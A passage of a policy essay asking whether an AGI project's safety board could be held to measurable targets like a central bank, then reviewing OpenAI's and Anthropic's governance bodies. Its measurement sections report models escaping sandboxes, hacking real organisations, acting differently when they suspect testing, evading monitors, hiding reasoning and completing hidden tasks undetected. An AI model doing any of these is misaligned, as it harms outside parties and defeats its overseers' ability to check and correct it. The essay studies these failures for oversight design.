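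It is also hard to know how much blame a central bank deserves. Interest rates take a year or two to affect prices, so Britain's inflation peak in October 2022 partly reflected decisions from early 2021, before anyone knew that Russia would invade Ukraine. In December 2021 the ECB's staff predicted inflation of 3.2 per cent for 2022, but the actual figure was 8.4 per cent. A fair judge has to ask whether the forecast was reasonable when the bank made it, as Brash's directors did, but that makes it easier for the bank to make excuses. The ECB left its rates unchanged until inflation was above 8 per cent, which is hard to explain by lags alone.

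The Fed's employment goal, which has no number, is looser still. The lowest unemployment rate an economy can sustain without rising inflation can't be observed directly, and it changes over time. In January 2012 most FOMC members put the long-run rate at 5.2 to 6 per cent. By the end of 2019 their median estimate was 4.1 per cent. A fixed target of 5.5 per cent would have required the Fed to slow the economy unnecessarily. But without a number, the Fed can always claim that employment justifies its policy.

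### Dismissing the statistician

An inflation target is only as trustworthy as the people who measure inflation. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles the unemployment rate and the consumer price index, and it supplies most of the prices behind the index the Fed targets. On 1 August 2025 it reported weak hiring in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. Within hours, Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged.

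The commissioner's term is four years "unless sooner removed", and removal requires no cause. The Fed's governors have much more protection than the official whose figures the public uses to judge them. One dismissal can't easily change the figures, because career staff compile them and the commissioner normally sees them only when they are final. But a loyal commissioner could change the methods or cut back surveys over time. Even if nobody interferes, people may stop believing a low inflation figure after seeing what happened to the last commissioner.

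Other governments have gone further. Argentina's government replaced senior staff at its statistics office in 2007. The economist Alberto Cavallo later used online supermarket prices to measure inflation over the next four years and found that it was about 20 per cent a year, while the official figure was about 8 per cent. In Turkey, President Erdoğan replaced the head of the statistics office in January 2022, weeks after it had reported a sharp rise in inflation. Outsiders could check Argentina's figures because shop prices are public. If a board's performance depended on data that only the board could see, even an honest statistician might be unable to show that the published figures were false.

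### Financial stability, a goal without a number

Central banks also have to prevent financial crises, but no statistic measures the ones they prevent. Bailey said in his April 2026 speech that success in financial stability comes "when nothing happens". Wilkins adds that problems can take years to surface, so officials have a reason to delay unpopular action.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, to which Wilkins belongs, looks for risks to the whole financial system and can make banks hold more capital, the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses. The Treasury sends the committee a letter each year with its priorities, and MPs question the committee's members. The committee publishes a report on risks twice a year, with indicators such as household debt and credit growth.

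Its most concrete evidence comes from stress tests. The Bank of England invents a severe recession, and the large banks estimate how much they would lose. A bank that has £12 of capital for every £100 of risk-adjusted assets and would lose £4 is left with £8, so it passes if the minimum is £7. In the 2025 scenario, house prices fell by 28 per cent and unemployment rose to 8.5 per cent, and all seven banks passed. The Co-operative Bank fell short in 2014, as did Royal Bank of Scotland in 2016.

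An inflation miss leaves less room for disagreement than a financial crisis does. The Bank of England's stress tests show whether banks could survive a recession that the Bank has imagined, but in September 2022 the danger came from pension funds that had used borrowed money to bet on government bonds. When Kwarteng's tax cuts sent bond prices down, the funds had to sell bonds quickly, which pushed prices down further. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the fall. The committee had examined these funds in 2018, but prices moved faster than regulators had planned for. One could call this a success because the Bank stopped the crisis within days, or a failure because the funds were so fragile.

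This difficulty is partly why Bailey considers independence less robust for financial stability. Firms that dislike a rule can appeal to the government, which then has to choose between them and the central bank. Lobbying grows as the last crisis recedes, even though banks should build up their defences in good times. Bailey likes to quote the economist Hyman Minsky, who warned that people ignore such dangers once a crisis is long past.

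Bank capital, Bailey's example of such a conflict, shows how hard it is to tell whether a decision reflects good judgement or political pressure. In November 2024 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, asked the committee to do more to support economic growth. In December 2025 the committee lowered its benchmark for bank capital from about 14 to about 13 per cent of risk-adjusted assets. It gave technical reasons, and it may have been right. But if it was wrong, the public may not find out until the next crisis, whereas a mistaken rate cut would usually show up in the inflation figures within two years.

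As a remedy, Bailey suggests giving central banks a single objective, the value of money. Monetary policy would protect what a pound can buy, and financial stability policy would ensure that a pound in one bank is always worth the same as a pound in another. This would make financial stability easier to explain, but a bank deposit can keep its full value for years while the bank takes dangerous risks. Bailey accepts that this definition of stability may be too narrow, since households and firms need more from the financial system than safe deposits.

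An AGI board's safety mandate would be closer to a financial stability mandate than to an inflation target. Each year without an accident would make the board's restrictions look less necessary to AI companies and politicians, even if the restrictions had prevented one.

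## Whether AI safety can be measured as well as inflation

If a legislature wanted to hold an AGI project's board to a safety mandate as firmly as a central bank is held to an inflation target, it would first have to decide what to measure. The table lists five possible measures. AI developers or researchers already produce some version of each.

| Candidate target | What someone would count | Who counts now | How a project could game it |
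|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Unauthorised or harmful actions that affect real people | Mostly developers | Search less, or call events minor |
| Misbehaviour in tests | Share of scenarios in which a model breaks the rules | Developers and a few outside testers | Choose easier scenarios, or train on similar ones |
| Dangerous capabilities | Scores on tests of hacking, weapons knowledge and so on | Mostly developers, with outside experts | Test half-heartedly, or move the threshold |
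| Probability of catastrophe | Expert estimates | Developers and forecasting panels | Choose optimistic experts |
| Compliance with a safety framework | Promises kept | Mostly developers | Make vague promises, or amend them |

### Counting incidents

Incident counts are the measure of AI safety closest to the inflation rate, because they record what has happened to people and organisations, but they depend on how hard people look for incidents.

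In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its Claude models' actions in the tests and found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

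Anthropic knew of none of these cases before the review, so a target of fewer incidents would have penalised it for looking. Aviation has a partial answer to this problem. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations have usually escaped a penalty, which gives regulators more reports to learn from. An AGI board could similarly face penalties for hiding incidents but not for finding them.

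Someone would also have to decide how much each incident matters. A price index weights goods by how much people spend on them, so a rise in rents counts for more than a rise in the price of salt. Nobody has agreed on how to weight a model reading a forbidden file against one attacking a stranger's computer.

### Misbehaviour in tests

Safety evaluations test whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves dangerously, without waiting for real harm. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes one that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Testers give the model a routine task in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files and networks it can reach. They have deliberately weakened the sandbox and left something outside it that would help with the task. They record whether the model reaches outside and what it does there.

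*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in what is probably the same test, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios. The figure was 39 per cent for Mythos 5, released five months earlier. A legislature could easily turn this measure into a target, such as 1 per cent by the end of next year. But O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases. The result can therefore differ by a factor of ten depending on whether the test counts any move outside the sandbox as misbehaviour or only the misuse of what is there.

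The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitoring program watched their actions. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that in the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try. If those runs counted as failures to escape, the rate would be about 16 per cent (0.36 × 45).

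Mythos 5.2 did about twelve times better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test, but at least three times worse than earlier models in AISI's. Both results can be right, because Anthropic measured what the model does when nobody asks it to escape, while AISI measured what it can do when told to escape. The public needs both figures, but a board that could choose its own target would be tempted to choose Anthropic's measure.

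A model's measured safety also depends on the strength of the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports tests in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded 9 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1 and 3 per cent against another Anthropic model, Opus 5. A stronger version of the attacker succeeded 57 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1 and 91 per cent against Opus 5, so the choice of attacker changes which model appears safer.

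Statistics offices keep inflation figures comparable by pricing the same basket of goods and updating the basket on a schedule. A fixed AI test goes out of date much faster, because models soon reach the top of the scale. Anthropic did not run several of its older tests of AI research skill on Mythos 5.1, since recent models had already beaten the best human scores on them.

### What a clean record can prove

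Suppose a model fails a fraction *p* of the time, and testers run *n* independent tests. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

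This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a model failing once in 1,000 passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | practically zero |

Even 3,000 tests without a failure can't safely rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, because a model with that rate has about a one in 20 chance of passing them all. If that model then handled a million tasks a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day.

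Real tests usually provide less evidence than this, because they are seldom independent. The stronger attacker failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the formula gives an upper bound of 3/2,826, or about 0.1 per cent. But the requests came from at most 40 scenarios, and attempts in the same scenario tend to end the same way. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the requests were spread evenly across 40 scenarios, m would be about 71. With a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 355 independent tests, and the bound would rise to 0.8 per cent. With perfect correlation, they would be equivalent to only 40, and the bound would be about 7 per cent.

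The requests were not representative either, because safety filters had diverted about 64 per cent of the traffic to an older model. Every successful attack came through that model, so the clean record covers only the requests that the filters did not divert.

AI developers can test their products at less expense than most industries can. Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts to assess Mythos 5.1, whereas an airline can't crash thousands of aircraft to learn how they fail. A mandate could reasonably require evidence that a specific failure happens less than once in 10,000 tries, but no realistic number of tests would be enough for a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

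### Models that recognise a test

AI models often recognise when they may be under test, whereas a shop can't tell when a price collector is about to visit. This evaluation awareness can make the models' test behaviour unrepresentative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

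A model that suspects it is being tested does not always act differently. Anthropic looked for cases where it did by examining the model's internal workings during Anthropic's own behavioural tests. In 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded that awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of the effect's size or even its direction.

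A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nobody real will suffer. AISI found that the second possibility is serious in July 2026, when it gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations, where the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model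 believes it is in a simulation.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The same doubt applies to the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent in the sandbox test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested.

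Monitoring models in real use avoids some of this difficulty. Anthropic's monitors caught Mythos 5.1 getting round safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs they examined. But if a monitor catches only half of such cases, the true rate is twice the recorded one. For this reason, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its figures for detected cheating as lower bounds.

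Monitoring is also getting harder. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives monitors a chance to spot bad intentions, but newer models need to write down less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

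### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, where money supply growth became a less reliable guide once governments targeted it. People now call this Goodhart's law and apply it to any measure that becomes a target.

A central bank that meets its inflation target has usually done its job, because stable consumer prices are close to what the public wants. Targets for the money supply were less closely tied to what the public wanted. Most measures of AI safety are only indirect signs of safety, so a project can improve its results on them without becoming safer.

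A developer could make a safety measure misleading by accident. If it penalises a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applies to what the model writes in its reasoning, the model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts instead of learning to stop taking them. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts and mentioned 80 before the penalty, and still takes 100 afterwards but mentions only 40. The visible number has halved, but the model is no safer. A board that targeted this number could report a great improvement in good faith. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from many organisations, warns that the ability to monitor models' reasoning may be fragile and urges developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

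One precaution is to exclude the measure used to judge the board from training, so that nobody optimises a model against it. That would be hard to enforce if the project ran both the training and the tests.

### Thresholds and frameworks

A threshold for dangerous capabilities is less like a numerical target than the word "threshold" suggests. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.22 for experts. No formula turns these scores into a yes or no answer. Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident that the model had crossed the threshold, and applied the safeguards as though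 it had.

Experts can also disagree about how dangerous a model is. When chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a weapon, two compared it to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while another found it a very weak assistant and gave it a score of zero.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends largely on whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's own progress. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short, based partly on internal indicators that it omits from the public version of its risk report. METR, an independent non-profit that tests AI models, broadly agreed about the model's abilities but noted that it was not checking compliance with any threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes Anthropic's decision that the next model also fell short. It cites a METR estimate from the same month that AI was speeding up research inside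 Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. When the estimate is so uncertain and so close to the threshold, the decision depends on who makes it. Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents regularly, thinks Anthropic mostly decides well but relies on intuition.

Compliance with a published safety framework is easier to check, at least where the framework makes a definite promise, such as to test every new model before release. California law requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. But the developer writes the promises. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. Such changes can be justified, because old tests become outdated and companies learn which risks matter. But New Zealand's government also had reasons for widening its inflation range just as the central bank was missing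 it. If an outside body had to approve each change before it took effect, the board could not loosen a threshold because a model was about to cross it.

### What aircraft and nuclear reactors can teach

The best argument for putting a number on catastrophe is that other industries already do. European and American regulators require that any failure of an airliner's systems that could cause a catastrophe should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They derived the figure from experience. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million hours, and about a tenth of them came from system failures. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this kind:

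1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Nobody could prove this by flying, because it would take 3 billion hours of flying without a failure. Engineers instead calculate it from the reliability of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

Nuclear regulators make similar calculations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate one would expect two such accidents. The cores of at least five large reactors have melted, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Many of those reactors predated the benchmark, but Fukushima also shows how a calculation can go wrong if it treats failures as independent. The 2011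 tsunami disabled most of the plant's backup generators at once.

Assuming that failures are independent would be a problem for an AGI project too. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, point out that developers often build AI monitors from their own internal models. If a model and its monitor share a flaw, the chance that both fail could be almost as high as the chance that one does. There are also no tables of failure rates for the parts of an AI model, as there are for pumps and valves.

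Aviation regulators face a smaller version of this problem with ordinary software. They require stricter development and checking where a failure would do more harm, rather than asking manufacturers to calculate how often the software will fail. Process targets like these are probably the most useful thing AI can borrow from aviation. They can be demanding and easy to audit, though a project could follow every step and still build something dangerous.

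### Safety cases and forecasts

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. The operator has to explain why an installation is safe, so the regulator can look for the weakest step in the argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues in much the same way, through eight numbered claims, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. One claim is that the models probably can't do much in secret. Another is that severe, widespread misbehaviour that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic thinks.

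Words such as "very unlikely" are hard to hold anyone to. In the 1950s Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, asked colleagues what probability they had in mind when they agreed to call an invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Anthropic's overall rating for this risk has the same problem. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary of the risk from Mythos 5, changing "low" to "very low" to match the rest of the document. In August it raised the rating to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain. The public can't tell whether that meant the risk was twice as high or ten times as high.

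A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. An official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the danger. An AGI board would need reviewers who were appointed by someone other than the board and whose job was to find fault with the safety case.

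Forecasting panels could supply the missing numbers, but their estimates can differ widely. In Karger and colleagues' *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions put it at 0.38 per cent. Experience will do little to settle such a disagreement. If one panel put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, the probability of ten years without one would be about 90 per cent on the first estimate and 99 per cent on the second.

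Panels would be more useful for forecasting events that happen often enough for their forecasts to be checked. They could forecast how many serious incidents a project will report next year, or whether outside testers will break its safeguards within a week. If a board was repeatedly too optimistic about such questions, the legislature would have a reason to distrust its judgement about larger ones.

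### Who does the measuring

The Fed cannot dismiss the head of the statistics office that measures inflation, although the US president can and did in 2025. In AI, the organisation being tested often employs the testers. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. METR had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

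A developer's safety researchers may produce findings that embarrass their employer. The developer has good reasons to protect sensitive information, some of which could help thieves or rivals. But if it writes the rules on such information, investigates alleged breaches and decides the penalty, its employees may be wary of telling outside testers about problems. A law could help by naming the outside bodies that safety staff may speak to and letting an independent tribunal review dismissals.

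Monika_j and Hobbhahn propose placing independent evaluators inside developers to test specific safety claims, and a first pilot with OpenAI is under way or planned. These evaluators would see far more than METR did in ten days. They would also work daily alongside the people they were judging, so the developer should have no say in their pay or promotion.

A government body could also do the measuring. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced a regular publication on what advanced AI can do. One of its measures is how long the institute's testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, although the testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tried. The measure has several features of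 a good statistic, since an outsider measures it, it has a natural unit, and developers can't easily improve it without strengthening the safeguards.

AISI is independent of the developers but not of ministers. Its tests can also be dangerous, a problem statisticians seldom face. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the Mythos 5 incident and resumed most evaluations around the start of October. A mandate that relied on one measuring body would have to allow for such interruptions.

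### Which parts of a mandate could have a number now

A legislature could set deadlines now. It could give the board a few days to report a serious incident, as Congress did for the Fed's emergency loans, and require a minimum period of outside testing before release. It could also set the share of the project's internal AI activity that monitors must cover. These requirements would be easy to check, and the board would have few excuses for missing them, so the penalty could be automatic.

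A legislature could also set a target for how well the monitors work. Testers can plant misbehaviour and, because they know what they planted, count how much of it the monitors catch. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 completed a hidden side task without detection in up to 22 per cent of attempts. The legislature could require a much lower figure, and 300 independent planted cases without a miss would give an upper bound of 1 per cent on the miss rate. An outside body would have to choose the cases and keep changing them, since a board could otherwise meet the target with easy ones.

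There could be provisional limits on how often a model misbehaves in specific ways, such as using stolen credentials. Board members should not automatically lose their seats when a model exceeds a limit, because the measured rates still depend too much on the design of the test and on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Exceeding a limit could instead delay the model's release until outside reviewers have examined the cause.

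The most important part of the mandate is avoiding a catastrophe, and no one can yet measure that with a number the public could check. The board could still publish a safety case that gives a probability for each claim instead of using words like "unlikely". Most of those probabilities would be rough guesses, but some would be for events that happen often enough to reveal errors in the board's estimates before a catastrophe occurs.

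## What boards and trusts at AI developers have shown

The closest equivalents to an insulated board for an AGI project are bodies that AI developers set up for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a board or trust the power to put a public mission ahead of profit. Their founders were more worried about investors than about politicians, but these bodies share a central bank board's difficulty of making an unpopular decision and surviving it.

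### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. When it set up a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control. The board chose its own members, and no investor could dismiss or outvote them. On paper, they were better protected than the Fed's governors, whom a president can remove for cause.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had been "not consistently candid" with it. Within three days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, and according to the letter it had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees. Many employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about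 $86 billion. On the fifth day the board agreed to take Altman back, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left.

Microsoft had no legal power over OpenAI's board, just as Nixon had none over interest rates when Burns chaired the Fed. The board gave way because the employees could leave and take most of the project's value with them. A central bank is much less exposed to this pressure, because the Fed's governors could still vote on interest rates if every economist there threatened to join a commercial bank. The pressure might also be weaker at a dominant AGI project, since its staff would have nowhere comparable to go.

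The directors also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of those who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. The directors also had less direct control than the Fed's governors, who help set interest rates themselves. OpenAI's directors mostly had to choose between accepting what the managers did and replacing them.

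A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board concluded that trust between him and the directors had broken down, and that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. It also found that the old board had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond. A president has to give a Fed governor a chance to respond before removing them. If the board had heard Altman's side and published its evidence, it might have kept more of the staff.

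### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. To get the plan past the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI promised that decisions about safety and security would come before financial considerations, according to Fortune (2025). The promise ranks goals, as the EU treaty does for the ECB, though it sets no numerical target.

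The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the whole group and is chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the headline of SecurityWeek's report on the agreements, the committee can halt unsafe releases, a far more precise power than dismissing a chief executive. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend all of the company board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. The Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked for the US government's AI testing centre, on the same footing, as a committee member and non-voting observer on the company's board.

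These arrangements correct two faults of the 2023 board by giving the committee a right to information and letting state officials hold the company to promises it has made. But the Foundation is less financially independent than the Fed, because its wealth consists largely of its stake in the company. Withholding a profitable model would also make the Foundation poorer, whereas the Fed's governors can raise interest rates without reducing the Fed's budget.

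Outsiders also know very little about what the committee does. When an interviewer asked Kolter in 2025 whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

The best opportunity to learn more came in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in tests of whether it behaves as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

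This shows that a developer will sometimes give up a release because of its own tests, even with strong rivals, but not that the committee works. An employee explained the decision, and it is unclear whether the committee ordered it, approved it or merely heard about it. This matters because managers who shelve one model voluntarily are free to release the next one. If the decision were about an interest rate, the public could learn the FOMC's role from its minutes and votes within weeks. OpenAI could make its committee's role equally clear by publishing the committee's vote on each major release, with any secret technical details removed.

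### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023 Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gave a special class of shares to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. The shares carry no right to profits, but they let the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic said it expected the trust to leave everyday business alone and focus on extreme risks, for example by making sure that leaders had reasons to test future models carefully rather than rush to be first.

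Anthropic's trust started with one of five board seats and now elects four of seven. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) describes the rules since the company went public in November 2026. The seven co-founders together hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, enough to fill the other three seats. Amazon and Google each own more than 13 per cent of the company, but their shares have no vote on general matters.

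The trust's majority on the board has been fragile in practice. Anthropic announced that the trust gained its majority with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. But Jay Kreps, another director the trust had chosen, resigned in May 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that his seat was still empty in early October, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. If they had split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally have cast the deciding vote. The trust lost its majority for more than four months even though nobody had weakened its legal powers. The Fed reduces this risk by letting a governor whose term has expired stay until a successor arrives, though that wouldn't help after a resignation.

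### One-year trustees

The trust has five places, one of which was vacant when Anthropic went public. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Recent choices include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist appointed in October 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

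In July 2026 the trustees also appointed Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014. He had four-year terms and protection from dismissal over policy as Fed chair, but his term as a trustee lasts one year and his colleagues can decline to renew it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that short terms make trustees face frequent review by their peers. The drawback is that a majority of trustees could in principle replace everyone else within a year, while a president usually needs three or four years to appoint a majority of the Fed's Board.

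Trustees can also move straight to the company they oversee. Tino Cuéllar, a law professor and former judge, became an Anthropic trustee in January 2026 and later stepped down to join the company. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. To prevent such doubts, a Fed governor who leaves before their term ends must wait two years before working for a member bank. A similar rule would be easy to write for an AGI board, but it would shrink a pool of candidates already so small that Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, is now at the OpenAI Foundation.

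### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and provided ways to amend it. Under the 2023 rules, the trustees and stockholders could agree on changes. The trustees and the board could also do so until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority grows over time, because Anthropic expected to learn from experience and expected the stakes to rise. The company has not published the thresholds, and loops pointed out before the share sale that the trust agreement was secret.

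Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, describes a class of shares that gives employees votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

If that reading is right, the people who could undo Anthropic's trust are the company's leaders and staff, much the same groups that defeated OpenAI's board. They know the technology well, and many joined because they worry about its dangers. But they also own shares, so they would lose money if the trust's directors held back a profitable model. McCallum's objection to central bank contracts applies here too, because the trust binds Anthropic only to the extent that overruling it would hurt the people who can do so.

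Morley and colleagues say that the company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders can go to court to enforce the trust agreement, but they mention no such right for the public, whose interests the trust is supposed to protect. OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general are better in this respect because voters elect those officials.

Anthropic has also planned for its founders' departure. Once most of them have left and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow an outside investor trying to take over the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

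### Set against the Fed and the ECB

| | Fed's Board | ECB's Governing Council | OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main power | Majority of the votes on US interest rates | Sets euro interest rates | Can halt a release | Elects four of seven directors |
| Who appoints members | President and Senate | European Council; each euro country | The Foundation | Sitting trustees |
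| Term | 14 years | 8 years; national governors at least 5 | Unclear | 1 year, renewable |
| Who can remove them | President, for cause | Court of Justice; a national governor's own state | No shareholder can | Other trustees can decline to renew |
| Money | Levy on the Reserve Banks | Capital from national central banks | Foundation's stake in the company | Resources from the company |
| Information | Own staff and bank examiners | Own staff and national central banks | Chair attends company board meetings | Can ask, but the company can refuse some requests |
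| Published reasons | Minutes, votes and later transcripts | Accounts without votes | Confidential proceedings | No regular public account |
| Mandate | Three goals, unranked | Price stability first | Safety before finances | Balance profit, people affected and public benefit |

Neither AI body has all the protections that a central bank normally has. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they depend on it for information and resources. Under the 2023 agreement, Anthropic may refuse the trustees' requests in order to protect confidential customer information, or when the effort would clearly be out of proportion to the benefit. But the trust has a right to advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

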